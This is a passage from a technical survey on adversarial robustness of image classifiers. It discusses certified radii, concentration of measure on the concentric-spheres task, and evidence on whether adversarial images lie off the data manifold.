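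The certified radii are small for an attacker who may change every pixel. Changing each of the 150,528 values in an ImageNet input by 8/255 gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 12, four times the largest radius in the table. A radius of 0.5 covers an equal change to every value only if that change is less than about a third of one colour level (1/255). Smoothing with Gaussian noise is therefore a natural defence against perturbations of limited Euclidean length, but it is weak against the ℓ∞ attacks that most leaderboards use.

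### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent work on smoothing improves how the base classifier copes with noise, which can greatly affect how many images a method certifies. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares older methods, including one that uses Laplace rather than Gaussian noise. At an ℓ₁ radius of 0.5, that method certifies 12.8% of CIFAR-10 images when the network is trained normally and 60.4% when it is trained on noise.

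Instead of training a classifier on noisy images, one can remove the noise from each copy before passing it to an ordinary classifier. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, are good at this. According to *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), they achieve state-of-the-art results with off-the-shelf components. This approach can use a much stronger classifier than the one Cohen and colleagues used. The classifier in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) is 88.6% accurate on clean ImageNet images, although the paper certifies a sample of only 250 images.

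*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) attributes a loss of accuracy at larger radii to diffusion models that misestimate the noise, which makes the denoised images differ systematically from those the classifier was trained on. Training the classifier to handle this difference raised certified accuracy on MNIST at a radius of 1.25 from 89.8% to 92.0%.

The computation needed for sampling is also falling. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing* passes the noise through a linear approximation of the network, an approximation that Cohen and colleagues' theorem does not need. The paper reports certification almost ten times faster than standard smoothing, with higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

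Other researchers avoid sampling by building networks with a fixed limit on how fast the output can change, known as a Lipschitz bound. The gap between the top two scores at an image then gives a radius within which the prediction is guaranteed not to change. *LipNeXt* (2026), which extends this approach to networks with billions of parameters, criticizes smoothing because it can certify an image that is not robust. Existing methods keep the rate of such mistakes below 0.1%, but the paper considers even that too high where security is critical. The survey *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) reports that Lipschitz networks benefit from more training data, and that images from diffusion models have raised their certified accuracy by up to eight percentage points. Each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about five points.

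The highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is still uncertified. *Lipschitz Thinking* reports it as 74%, for an adversarially trained network that learned from 300 million generated images and used more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The network's developers expect accuracy to plateau at about 90%, and their fitted trend implies that reaching that level would take around 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many.

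## What does it mean to generalise on an adversarial subset of the data manifold?

The "very small, adversarial subset of the data manifold" that Novak and colleagues describe can only be the network's error set. An error set can have a tiny probability and still lie close to nearly every natural input, and this closeness makes the network vulnerable. Typical generalisation depends on the size of the error set, whereas robust generalisation depends on how much of the data lies near it. For some high-dimensional data, the size of the error set strictly limits how far it can be from the data. On the image datasets examined so far, this limit is too loose to explain much.

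### Errors, inputs near errors, and hard inputs

In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) distinguish a classifier's risk, which is its error rate μ(E), from its adversarial risk μ(E_ε). Here E_ε, the ε-expansion of the error set E, contains every input within distance ε of a point in E.

At RobustBench's ℓ∞ limit, the expansion of an ordinarily trained network's error set E contains practically every CIFAR-10 test image, so "very small" can describe E but not the inputs that an attacker can exploit. Yet it is odd to speak of "performance" on E, because every network has zero accuracy on its own error set. Networks differ in the size and location of their error sets.

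Adversarial examples can't be gathered once and used to test every network, because the inputs that count as hard change with the network. The phrase "adversarial subset" could also suggest a fixed collection of difficult natural inputs, such as photographs taken in poor light, which can be reused in this way. Accuracy on such a collection is worth knowing, but it is an ordinary average over a less common kind of input.

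### What a random test can detect

Suppose we test a network on N random inputs and find no errors. If its error rate were p, this would happen with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, or about e⁻ᵖᴺ. Setting this probability to 5% gives p ≈ 3/N. With 20 million samples, we can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1.5 in 10 million.

A low error rate limits the size of the error set but not its position. An error set with a probability of 1 in 10 million could be one compact region far from almost all the data, or it could be many tiny regions, with one beside almost every input. A random test would probably find no errors in either case. However, an attacker could do little against a network with the first kind of error set, but could fool a network with the second kind on nearly any input.

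An attack needs far fewer inputs because it starts from an ordinary input and searches for an error nearby. If most inputs have an error within ε, most of a small random sample will too. Gilmer and colleagues used only 100 starting points per network to estimate the average distance to an error.

### An experiment on concentric spheres

Gilmer and colleagues used their two concentric spheres to test whether a network whose error rate was too low to detect could still have errors close to its data. The spheres had radii of 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions, with data distributed uniformly on each. The network had two hidden layers of ReLU units and was trained on 50 million different points. It made no errors on 10 million fresh points from each sphere. Gilmer and colleagues put its error rate below 1 in 10 million, but a network with exactly that rate would make no errors on 20 million points about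 14% of the time, so 1.5 in 10 million is a safer upper limit.

They then attacked the network with a version of projected gradient descent that stays on the data manifold. After each step, the attack rescales the point to its original length, which returns it to the sphere where it started. The altered point therefore keeps its true label and is as likely a sample as any other point on that sphere. The search runs for up to 1,000 steps and stops at the first error.

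The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. Even the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart, about seven times as far. The 0.18 figure is an upper bound on the true average distance to the nearest error, because the attack may miss the nearest one.

Two-dimensional slices through the input space help explain why random testing missed these errors. In a slice along two random directions, the network's boundary was close to the ideal circle midway between the spheres. In a slice through a point found by a long attack, the boundary was badly distorted, and the network confidently assigned some points of length greater than 2 to the inner sphere. When two such attack points defined the slice, the network misclassified the entire circle where the slice cut the outer sphere. A random sample almost never falls near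 any particular two-dimensional slice of a 500-dimensional space.

The effect depended on the dimension. In two dimensions, the same design made no errors on the spheres after training on only 100 points. With enough training, the attack found no errors at any tested dimension between 10 and 90. The average distance settled at about 0.7 in 100 dimensions and about 0.18 in 500 dimensions, even though the average loss on fresh data was below 10⁻⁹.

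### Why small error sets are close to everything on a sphere

Gilmer and colleagues proved that, for any classifier with a nonzero error rate on the inner sphere, typical points lie close to errors. The proof relies on an isoperimetric inequality, by which a cap (the part of a sphere on one side of a flat cut) is farther on average from the remaining points than any other set covering the same share of the sphere.

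The distance to a cap is easy to estimate. On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, each coordinate of a random point is approximately Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√n. A cap that contains a share μ of the sphere therefore begins at a height of Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n above the equator. Almost all points lie close to the equator, so this height is also roughly their average distance from the cap:

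d(E) ≤ about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ(E))/√n.

For an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions, the limit is 2.33/22.4 ≈ 0.10. On an ordinary globe, a cap covering 1% of the surface extends only about 11° from the pole, and most places are far from it. In 500 dimensions, a cap covering 1% of the sphere begins about 6° from the equator, and 98% of the sphere lies within 6° of the equator.

| Error rate on the inner sphere | Largest possible average distance to an error (500 dimensions) |
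|---|---|
| 1% | 0.104 |
| 0.1% | 0.138 |
| 1 in a million | 0.213 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.268 |

A network with a 1% error rate would have to reduce it by a factor of about 6,000 to double the distance.

A cap also has the smallest expansion of any set of its size, as *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) notes in its analysis of the spheres. This bounds the share of vulnerable points as well as the average distance to an error. If a classifier errs on 1% of the inner sphere, at least 98% of the sphere lies within 0.2 of an error. The calculation is the same as for Gaussian noise around a single image, but applied to the data distribution.

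Gilmer and colleagues tested the limit on 60 networks, ranging from one with a single hidden layer to an eight-layer ReLU network with 29 million parameters. They trained the networks on anywhere from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply, and measured each network's error rate and the average distance to the nearest error several times during training. The distances were always close to the limit. A few slightly exceeded it, probably because the attack had missed the nearest errors.

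This comparison covers only networks whose error rates were high enough to measure with a million samples. The network in the first experiment was too accurate to include, and it seems to have done worse than the geometry requires. It made no errors in 10 million samples from the inner sphere, which implies an error rate there below about 3 in 10 million. That rate would allow an average distance of at least 0.22, but the measured distance was 0.18.

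Gilmer and colleagues draw two conclusions about this dataset. First, a network with errors close to the limit can become substantially more robust only by making fewer errors. Second, adversarial examples have no distinguishing feature, since a typical misclassified point is a short step away from points that the network classifies correctly. Attacks and random sampling find errors from the same set. Novak and colleagues' contrast between two kinds of generalisation still holds here, but as a contrast between two measurements of that set, because the manifold has no separate adversarial part on which to measure performance.

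### Right on average with the wrong coefficients

How can a network be so accurate and still have errors everywhere? Gilmer and colleagues studied this with a network simple enough to analyse exactly. It has one hidden layer, whose units square their inputs, and it adds up the results. After a suitable rotation of the input x into coordinates zᵢ, its decision boundary is the ellipsoid

Σᵢ αᵢzᵢ² = 1,

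where the coefficients αᵢ depend on the learned weights. The network assigns a point to the inner sphere if the sum is below 1 and to the outer sphere if it is above 1.

The network is perfectly accurate exactly when all 500 coefficients αᵢ lie between 0.592 and 1. The inner sphere contains the point at distance 1 along axis i, where the sum is αᵢ, so αᵢ must not exceed 1. The outer sphere contains the point at distance 1.3 along the same axis, where the sum is 1.69αᵢ. This sum must be at least 1, so αᵢ must be at least 1/1.69, or about 0.592.

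High average accuracy requires much less. A random point on the inner sphere has about 1/500 of its squared length along each axis, so the sum is close to the average of the coefficients. Only that average has to lie in the interval, provided that the coefficients don't vary too much. To estimate the error rate, write the random point as u/‖u‖, where the uᵢ are independent standard Gaussian variables. The network errs when Σ(αᵢ − 1)uᵢ² is positive. This is a sum of many independent terms, so it is approximately Gaussian with mean m = Σ(αᵢ − 1) and variance s² = 2Σ(αᵢ − 1)², and

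error rate on the inner sphere ≈ Φ(m/s).

Suppose that half the coefficients are 0.4 and half are 1.2. All 500 are wrong, but their average is 0.8. The formula gives m = −100 and s ≈ 14.1, so the estimated error rate on the inner sphere is Φ(−7.07), which is below 1 in a trillion. The estimate for the outer sphere is even lower.

An attacker could easily find errors in this network, although random testing would never reveal them. Nearly every point on the inner sphere has about half its squared length in each group of coordinates, and it becomes an error when more than three quarters is in the group with coefficient 1.2. This takes a rotation of about 15°, or a step of about 0.26.

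Trained networks show the same pattern. With unlimited training data, the quadratic network learned a perfect solution, with every coefficient in the interval. With only a million training points, it made no errors on 20 million random samples but still had adversarial examples. Gilmer and colleagues report two sets of figures for such a network, perhaps from different training runs. In one, 325 of the 500 coefficients are wrong and the estimated error rate is 10⁻²⁰. In the other, 394 are wrong and the estimated rate is 10⁻¹¹.

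A network can also be accurate while ignoring much of its input. In 2,000 dimensions, a classifier that sums the squares of only 38% of the coordinates has an estimated error rate of 10⁻¹⁴. Gilmer and colleagues found similar behaviour in a trained quadratic network with 1,000 hidden units for 2,000 input dimensions. Such a network cannot respond to at least 1,000 directions, so it must assign any outer-sphere point along them to the inner sphere. Its estimated error rates were nevertheless 10⁻²¹ on the inner sphere and 10⁻⁹ on the outer one. A network may therefore need to be much larger to make no errors than to reach a very low error rate.

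In another experiment, Gilmer and colleagues started the quadratic network from a perfect solution and continued training. At the start, the network assigned the outer class a probability of 0.0016 on the inner sphere and 0.9994 on the outer sphere, so the loss was small but not zero. Further training lowered the average loss on test data but sharply raised the worst-case loss, and after 1,000 steps an attack could again find errors. This happened because training minimises average loss, which can keep falling after the network has stopped making errors. The network's output at a typical point depends very little on any single coefficient, so a coefficient can drift out of the interval without raising the average loss. The experiment is direct evidence that training can raise worst-case loss while lowering average loss, though only for one network on one artificial task.

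### Why no fixed test set is enough

The quadratic network also shows why nobody can collect the hard inputs in advance. Two such networks, A and B, could each have one coefficient of 1.2, on the first axis in A and the second in B, with all other coefficients at 0.8. On the inner sphere, A misclassifies exactly the points with more than half their squared length along the first axis. None of these points can have more than half along the second axis, so B classifies them all correctly. On a test set made from all of A's errors, A would score zero and B would score 100%, although the two networks are equally flawed.

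Hard inputs need not look unusual as a group either. *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy* (2021) moves each data point straight in or out to the other sphere, gives it that sphere's label, and calls the result the original's adversarial point. If the two spheres are equally likely, these points together have the same distribution as ordinary data, because the data are uniform on each sphere. A network could misclassify the adversarial points of its entire training set and still have a low error rate on fresh samples. Those points would be hard for the network only because of how they relate to its training points.

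We can measure ordinary accuracy on random samples from a test distribution fixed before training, but measuring robust accuracy requires a new search for errors whenever the network changes. This is why adversarial training cannot simply reuse old adversarial examples.

### How much of this carries over to other data?

The theorem about the spheres applies only when the error rate is nonzero. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, say it covers even an optimal classifier, but the quadratic network with every coefficient in the interval is a counterexample. Enough data and a suitable model eliminated the errors, whereas the ReLU network still had errors near its data after 50 million training points.

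The choice of method matters here as much as the amount of data. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) constructs a feature that gives a near-perfect classifier of the spheres even under attack. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, fails on the outer sphere because a point there is typically 1.64 from a random point on the inner sphere but 1.84 from another random point on the outer sphere.

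The theorem also requires the data to have concentration of measure, which means that any set with a noticeable share of the probability, such as 1%, is close to almost every point. Mahloujifar and colleagues state the general result with a concentration function, h(α, ε), the smallest probability that the ε-expansion of a set can have if the set has probability at least α. Any classifier with risk α has an adversarial risk of at least h(α, ε). Caps give the value of h for the sphere, but h has to be estimated from samples for photographs.

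In a first attempt on MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues searched for an error set as far as possible from the data. They chose a half-space perpendicular to the first principal component, the direction along which the images vary most. On the sphere, the data vary equally in all directions, with a standard deviation of only 0.045 in 500 dimensions, so any half-space that contains 1% of the data is close to the rest. MNIST images vary much more in some directions than in others, so errors at the far end of the first principal component are far from most digits.

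| MNIST error set | Error rate | Average Euclidean distance to an error |
|---|---|---|
| Half-space along the first principal component | 1.0% | 6.59 |
| Ordinary convolutional network | 0.7% | 1.3 |
| Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network | 1.4% | 5.0 |

The last distance comes from an attack, so it is probably too high. Even so, adversarial training appears to have moved the errors much farther away while the number of errors increased, which would be impossible for networks already at the sphere's limit.

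### Estimates of concentration in image datasets

Mahloujifar and colleagues extended this search to perturbations of limited size and to error sets with more complicated shapes. For the ℓ∞ norm, they covered dense clusters of images with boxes and treated everything outside the boxes as the error set. On CIFAR-10, they found a set that grew from 5.94% of test images to only 18.13% when expanded by 8/255. Mądry and colleagues' network had an adversarial risk of 52.96% at the same limit, but it also had a higher ordinary error rate, 12.70%. A constructed set of comparable size to the network's error set grew from 14.22% to 29.21%, which left a smaller but still large gap. On MNIST, the constructed set grew to 8.28% and the network's adversarial risk was 10.70%, which seemed to show that the network was already close to the best possible robustness.

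*Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓₚ-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) overturned this last conclusion by returning to half-spaces and finding sets that expand much less. In a test on Gaussian data, for which the true answer is known, a set with 5% of the probability must expand to at least 25.95%. The half-space method found a set that expanded to 26.37%, while the best set from the earlier method expanded to 89.75%. On MNIST at a limit of 0.3, the half-space grew only from 1.25% to 1.75%, so concentration leaves far more room for improvement than the earlier estimate suggested.

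Their half-space for CIFAR-10 happens to contain the same share of images as the error set of the ordinarily trained network on RobustBench, which allows a direct comparison:

| CIFAR-10 error set | Share of images in it | Share within 8/255 of it |
|---|---|---|
| Half-space found by Prescott and colleagues | 5.22% | 6.28% |
| Ordinarily trained network on RobustBench | 5.22% | 100.0% |
| Top entry on RobustBench | 6.32% | at least 26.29% |

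One error set can thus be close to 6% of the images while another of the same size is close to all of them. On this dataset, the error rate hardly limits robustness, so the vulnerability of trained networks must come mostly from where their errors lie. Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration of measure does not explain why nobody has found a robust classifier for these benchmarks. *From Approximation to Emergence* similarly describes the sphere theorem as unlikely to explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

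But the half-space is only a set of images, and nobody has trained a classifier that errs there and nowhere else. Defining one by giving the true label outside the half-space and a wrong label inside requires already knowing all the true labels. Prescott and colleagues acknowledge that such a classifier may not be learnable. Their estimate also ignores which class each image belongs to. Real classifiers presumably make many of their errors where two classes resemble each other, not at the far end of a principal component. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that labels are essential for determining the limits of robustness. The true limit for a learnable classifier may therefore be well below the 93.7% robust accuracy that the half-space suggests.

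### Data confined to small volumes

Other theorems apply even to classifiers that make no errors, because they concern changes of label instead of distance to an error. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) considers inputs in a cube whose sides have length 1, the natural space for images with colour values from 0 to 1. Suppose that the probability density of a class never exceeds U, and that the classifier assigns less than half of the cube to this class. Then a random input from the class is either misclassified already or has a different label within Euclidean distance ε, with probability at least

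1 − U · e^(−πε²)/(2πε).

For U = 1 and ε = 1, this is 99.3% in any number of dimensions. In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, the diagonal of the cube has a length of about 55, so a step of length 1 is small by comparison.

The result depends on U being small, so the class must be spread over much of the cube. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, prove a kind of converse. If a robust classifier exists, at least one class must have nearly all its probability in a set whose volume shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. This is because an input is safe only if it lies at least ε inside the region the classifier assigns to its class, and removing a thin outer layer from a high-dimensional region removes almost all its volume. For example, if the radius of a 500-dimensional ball shrinks by a tenth, only about 10⁻²³ of its volume remains.

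Pal and colleagues call such data "concentrated", which is confusing because it means nearly the opposite of concentration of measure. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use "localized" instead. Localization alone is not enough for robustness, because two classes could occupy the same small region. Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier exists if the regions are also more than about 2ε apart. The concentric spheres meet this condition for any ε below 0.15, since they have no volume and a gap of 0.3, so a perfectly robust classifier of them exists. But the spheres also show concentration of measure, because a small share of either sphere is close to all the rest of it, so any classifier with a 1% error rate is fragile.

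Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested whether photographs are localized. For each class in three image collections, they enclosed the images in a box aligned with the principal components and computed its volume as e^(−λn), where n is the number of input values. For photographs of vegetable seeds, the average λ was 0.80 at a resolution of 32 × 32 and 2.91 at 96 × 96. Even the lower average λ corresponds to a volume of about 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷.

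With volumes this small, U is enormous and the theorem about the cube gives no useful guarantee. At λ = 0.80, the theorem begins to apply only when an attacker may change each colour value by about 0.5 on average (root mean square), which is enough to turn any picture uniformly grey. The volumes are rough estimates. To have more images than dimensions, the researchers had to generate at least 30,000 per class by rotating, cropping and otherwise altering the originals. At 96 × 96, this barely exceeds the 27,648 dimensions, so the narrowest sides of the box tend to look narrower than they are. But these volumes are so far from what the theorem requires that moderate errors would not change the conclusion.

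Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that attacks became easier as resolution rose from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400, across four network designs, with and without defences. They measured the smallest mean squared change per colour value that fooled a network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. For an adversarially trained EfficientNet on the seed photographs, this fell from 6.67 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.19 × 10⁻⁵, a factor of about 30. If localization were all that mattered, higher resolution should have made robustness easier to achieve.

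The trend depends on how one measures the perturbation. The larger images have 39 times as many colour values, so the total Euclidean length of the change rose slightly, from about 2.9 to 3.2. An attacker who spreads the change over the whole picture needs to alter each pixel much less, which makes the attack harder to see, but the network did not become more sensitive per unit of Euclidean distance. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the design of the networks or the way high-dimensional geometry interacts with the data.

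## Are adversarial images on the data manifold?

Ordinary adversarial images mostly lie off the data manifold, if the manifold contains only images that the data-generating process could have produced. The clearest evidence comes from two artificial tasks whose manifolds are known exactly. Classifiers also make errors on the manifold, as Gilmer and colleagues had already found on the concentric spheres. On one of the two artificial tasks, however, these errors are rare and mostly involve images that are hard to classify anyway. The evidence for photographs is weaker because researchers have to approximate the manifold before they can search it.

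### Searching a learned manifold

An ordinary attack may change any pixel within its size limit. An on-manifold attack has to stay among possible natural images, which requires some description of them. The usual substitute is a generative model with two parts. An encoder compresses an image x into a short list of numbers z, called its latent code, and a decoder turns a code back into an image. The attack leaves the pixels alone and looks for a change ζ to the code that maximises

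L(f(dec(z + ζ)), y),

where f is the classifier, y the correct label and L the loss, and no entry of ζ may exceed a limit η. Gradients pass back through both the classifier and the decoder, so projected gradient descent works as before.

A large enough change to the latent code can turn a 5 into a 6, and a classifier that then predicts "6" is correct. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) therefore count a decoded image as an on-manifold adversarial example only if the classifier gets it wrong and the original label y is still the most probable true class. They train a separate generative model for each class, so the decoder for 5s should produce only 5s.

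If the model approximates the manifold poorly, its decoder may produce images that no natural process would, and the search will favor them because they confuse the classifier. The decoder may also miss whole regions of the manifold, which makes the classifier look safer than it is. Labels become unreliable when one model covers all the classes. Stutz and colleagues tried using a single model with a tighter limit on ζ, and some attacks still crossed the true boundary between classes. Training on the resulting images slightly reduced test accuracy.

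Even before any attack, the decoder may not reproduce the picture given to the encoder. *Interpolated Joint Space Adversarial Training for Robust and Generalizable Defenses* (2021) compares adversarial training on CIFAR-10 using a generative adversarial network (GAN), which reproduces a given picture only roughly, and a flow model, which reproduces it exactly. With the flow model, the classifier's clean accuracy was about 10 points higher and its accuracy under ℓ∞ attack about 14 points higher. *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* (2020) avoids the mismatch by building a dataset entirely from the output of StyleGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet photographs. Every picture then lies exactly on the generator's manifold, which is known but is not the manifold of photographs.

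### How ordinary attacks leave the manifold

Stutz and colleagues built an artificial dataset, FONTS, to avoid the approximation. It consists of 28 × 28 pixel images of the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. The program that draws the letters is a perfect decoder. Stutz and colleagues attacked small convolutional networks with projected gradient descent, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.3. For each adversarial image, they searched for the closest image the program could draw of the same letter in the same typeface.

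The closest image was almost always the original, so the distance from the adversarial image to the manifold was about the full length of the perturbation. The perturbation was therefore nearly perpendicular to the manifold. The result was the same on EMNIST, a large collection of handwritten digits, where the flat space through each image's 50 nearest neighbours served as an approximation of the manifold around it.

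They also give a reason to expect this. A well-trained network has a loss close to zero all along the manifold near a typical image. If the loss doesn't change in any direction along the manifold, its gradient must be perpendicular to the manifold. An attack that follows the gradient therefore moves off the manifold immediately.

The right angle is weaker evidence than it looks. With the letter and typeface fixed, the FONTS manifold has only six dimensions (two each for shift and shear, one each for scale and rotation), while the images have 784. A random perturbation would have only 6/784 of its squared length along the manifold, so its distance from the manifold would be more than 99% of its length. For a 50-dimensional space around an EMNIST digit, the figure is still about 97%. The measurements show that attacks leave the manifold, but random noise does too, so leaving it can't be what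 distinguishes an adversarial perturbation from a typical one. The Jacobian norm averages over random directions, so it also mostly measures how a network responds off the manifold.

### On-manifold errors and generalisation

To find errors on the manifold, Stutz and colleagues attacked the latent codes of 2,500 test images. They used the true decoder for FONTS and learned decoders for EMNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. These errors were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples. They changed the content of the picture, for instance by removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover, whereas ordinary perturbations resembled random noise. On CelebA, most of the decoded faces were not very realistic.

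Stutz and colleagues argue that robustness to on-manifold attacks is "nothing different than generalization", because an on-manifold error is an image that could have appeared in the test set. They tested this by training five networks at each of several training set sizes, from 250 to 40,000 images. As the training set grew, test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell together. The relationship was clear on FONTS and EMNIST but weaker on Fashion-MNIST, where the learned decoder's images were less like real errors. The success rate of ordinary attacks barely changed with test error.

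The argument holds for each single error but is overstated as a claim about rates. A possible test image may be so improbable that no test set would contain it, as with the errors on the concentric spheres. The two rates probably moved together here because the latent spaces were small. The learned codes had ten dimensions, and Gilmer and colleagues found no errors in low dimensions once the network had enough data.

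The success rate of ordinary attacks may also have stayed flat simply because it was already near its maximum. For fully connected networks, it was close to 100% whatever the test error, so it could hardly show differences in robustness. Stutz and colleagues partly address this on CelebA, where the average size of the successful perturbation led to the same conclusion as the success rate.

On-manifold adversarial training perturbs the codes fed to a learned decoder, whereas ordinary adversarial training perturbs pixels. It reduced test error substantially on FONTS, especially when training images were scarce. The benefit was smaller on EMNIST and nearly disappeared on Fashion-MNIST. Replacing the decoder with adversarially chosen shifts, rotations and similar transformations restored the benefit on both datasets, and worked better than applying the same transformations at random. Neither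 version made the networks noticeably harder to attack by perturbing pixels.

Standard adversarial training made networks harder to attack, but it raised test error on FONTS and Fashion-MNIST. Stutz and colleagues attribute the higher error to the networks having to learn about noise patterns that never occur in the data. On FONTS, an adversarially trained network needed 1.5 to 2 times as many images to match the accuracy of a normally trained one.

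### A task with a known answer

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, went further by using a task in which a program can compute the correct label of any image on the manifold. Each 60 × 60 pixel image shows a curve, and the network has to tell whether the curve crosses itself. A latent code of 1,200 numbers determines 100 points along the curve, which determine both the image and the label. An attacker can therefore change the code freely, and the program recomputes the label afterwards.

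Kindermans and Staats trained a ResNet-34 on 66 million pictures without repeating any. It classified 98.75% of test pictures correctly. A pixel attack with a Euclidean length of 0.15, which is very hard to see, reduced this to 12.86%. They then attacked the latent code at nine sizes, and the most damaging attack left accuracy at 94.8%. Restricting the search to the manifold removed more than 90% of the adversarial errors. Larger changes to the code reduced accuracy less, because they often changed the true label too or made the curve easier to read.

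The 94.8% accuracy is probably somewhat too high, because it was measured only at the most effective attack size, and an image classified correctly at that size may be misclassified at another. Some attacks may also have skipped a small region of errors and crossed the true boundary, beyond which the network's new answer was correct. Neither problem seems large enough to account for a gap of 82 points.

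Since the program supplies the true labels, Kindermans and Staats could also measure how hard each misclassified picture was. They changed the picture's code until the true label flipped, and took the size of the smallest successful change as the picture's distance from the true class boundary. They chose the direction of the change using a network trained on a different family of curves, so that the tested network's mistakes wouldn't bias the search. About 6% of ordinary test pictures lay within the smallest distance they tried, compared with 53% of those the network got wrong. On-manifold adversarial errors were also closer to the true boundary than typical pictures, though not as close as ordinary mistakes. People also find many of these curves ambiguous. Pixel attacks, by contrast, succeeded on both easy and hard pictures.

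They also trained the network on pictures with added Gaussian noise (σ = 0.08), which they describe as inflating the manifold to include the adversarial images. Accuracy under the pixel attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%, and the remaining errors again lay near the true boundary. They conclude that leaving the manifold explains 92% of the successful attacks.

The half-space model makes much the same prediction without assuming anything about a manifold. If the boundary near an image is flat and the network misclassifies fewer than 3% of the image's noisy copies at σ = 0.08, then the boundary is more than 0.15 away. So this result doesn't show whether the attacks worked because they left the manifold or because the boundary was close. The latent attack is better evidence, since it changes where the attacker may search but not the network.

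It is less certain that photographs would behave the same way. The network's accuracy was 89.35% with about 33,000 training pictures and 97.95% with about two million, so a training set larger than ImageNet was still too small to reach the final result. Photographs also have ambiguous labels. The protection from noise training also weakened as resolution increased. At 120 × 120 pixels, an attack needs twice the Euclidean length to change each pixel by the same amount, and accuracy under this equivalent attack was 88.52%. On-manifold errors, however, became even rarer, with 98.62% accuracy under the strongest latent attack.

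### Attacks on photographs

Results on photographs seem to point the other way. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, compared pixel attacks with latent attacks on networks trained in four ways. The pixel limit was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, and all figures are accuracies:

| Training | CIFAR-10: clean | Pixel attack | Latent attack | ImageNet: clean | Pixel attack | Latent attack |
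|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.80% | 5.39% | 3.41% | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| On pixel attacks | 80.72% | 50.18% | 8.51% | 73.31% | 38.88% | 7.23% |
| On latent attacks | 78.93% | 3.21% | 26.66% | 78.10% | 0.03% | 27.53% |
| On both | 79.21% | 49.77% | 28.54% | 77.96% | 37.86% | 20.53% |

Training against one kind of attack gave little protection against the other, which supports Stutz and colleagues' view that the two kinds of robustness are distinct. Their prediction about accuracy holds only on ImageNet, where training on latent attacks raised clean accuracy by more than three points. On CIFAR-10, the same training lowered it by almost thirteen points, as one would expect from a generator that reproduces the images badly.

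Xiao and colleagues conclude that on-manifold examples succeed more often than off-manifold ones. For ordinarily trained networks, however, the difference is small on CIFAR-10 and slightly reversed on ImageNet. More importantly, the attacks being compared differ in size. A small change to the latent code can alter an image a great deal, and they acknowledge that the decoded images may be far from the originals. The table therefore doesn't show whether a network fails on plausible photographs or on the generator's distortions.

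To compare attacks of equal size, they restricted pixel perturbations to chosen directions. They computed the principal components of each class's training images, then treated the components with the most variance as an approximation of the manifold and those with the least as directions off it. Under attack, an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network had 12% accuracy when perturbations were limited to the top 500 components, 22% when they were limited to the bottom 500, and 5.27% when they could use all 3,072.

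High-variance directions were therefore somewhat more useful to the attacker, but both sets worked well. That isn't surprising, because a perturbation confined to 500 random directions needs to be only about √(3,072/500) ≈ 2.5 times as long as an unrestricted one. A mixture of 500 principal components also doesn't have to look like a photograph, so an attack within them can still leave the manifold. For an adversarially trained network, Xiao and colleagues report accuracies of 58.74% and 66.43% with 1,000 components, but they assign the lower figure to the low-variance directions, which conflicts with their conclusion that the high-variance ones are more dangerous.

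Nobody seems to have settled this question for photographs, and some later work assumes an answer. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) assumes that ordinary attacks drift off the manifold into regions specific to one network, and attributes their failure to fool other networks to this drift. It proposes pulling each step of the attack back towards the manifold.

### Why a boundary can be close off the manifold

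Training constrains a network only where there are data. This could leave the decision boundary far from an image along the data manifold but close to it in other directions, and there are two geometric accounts of how.

The boundary-tilting account comes from a 2016 paper by Tanay and Griffin. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) summarises it as the decision boundary tilting relative to the data manifold, so that it passes close to the data along directions in which the data hardly vary. Suppose all the data lie on a line, with one class at −1 and the other at 1. A perpendicular boundary through the midpoint is at distance 1 from both classes. If the boundary tilts about the midpoint by an angle θ, it still separates the classes perfectly, and an attacker who stays on the line still has to travel a distance of 1. But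 an attacker who can leave the line only has to travel cos θ, which is 0.17 at 80°.

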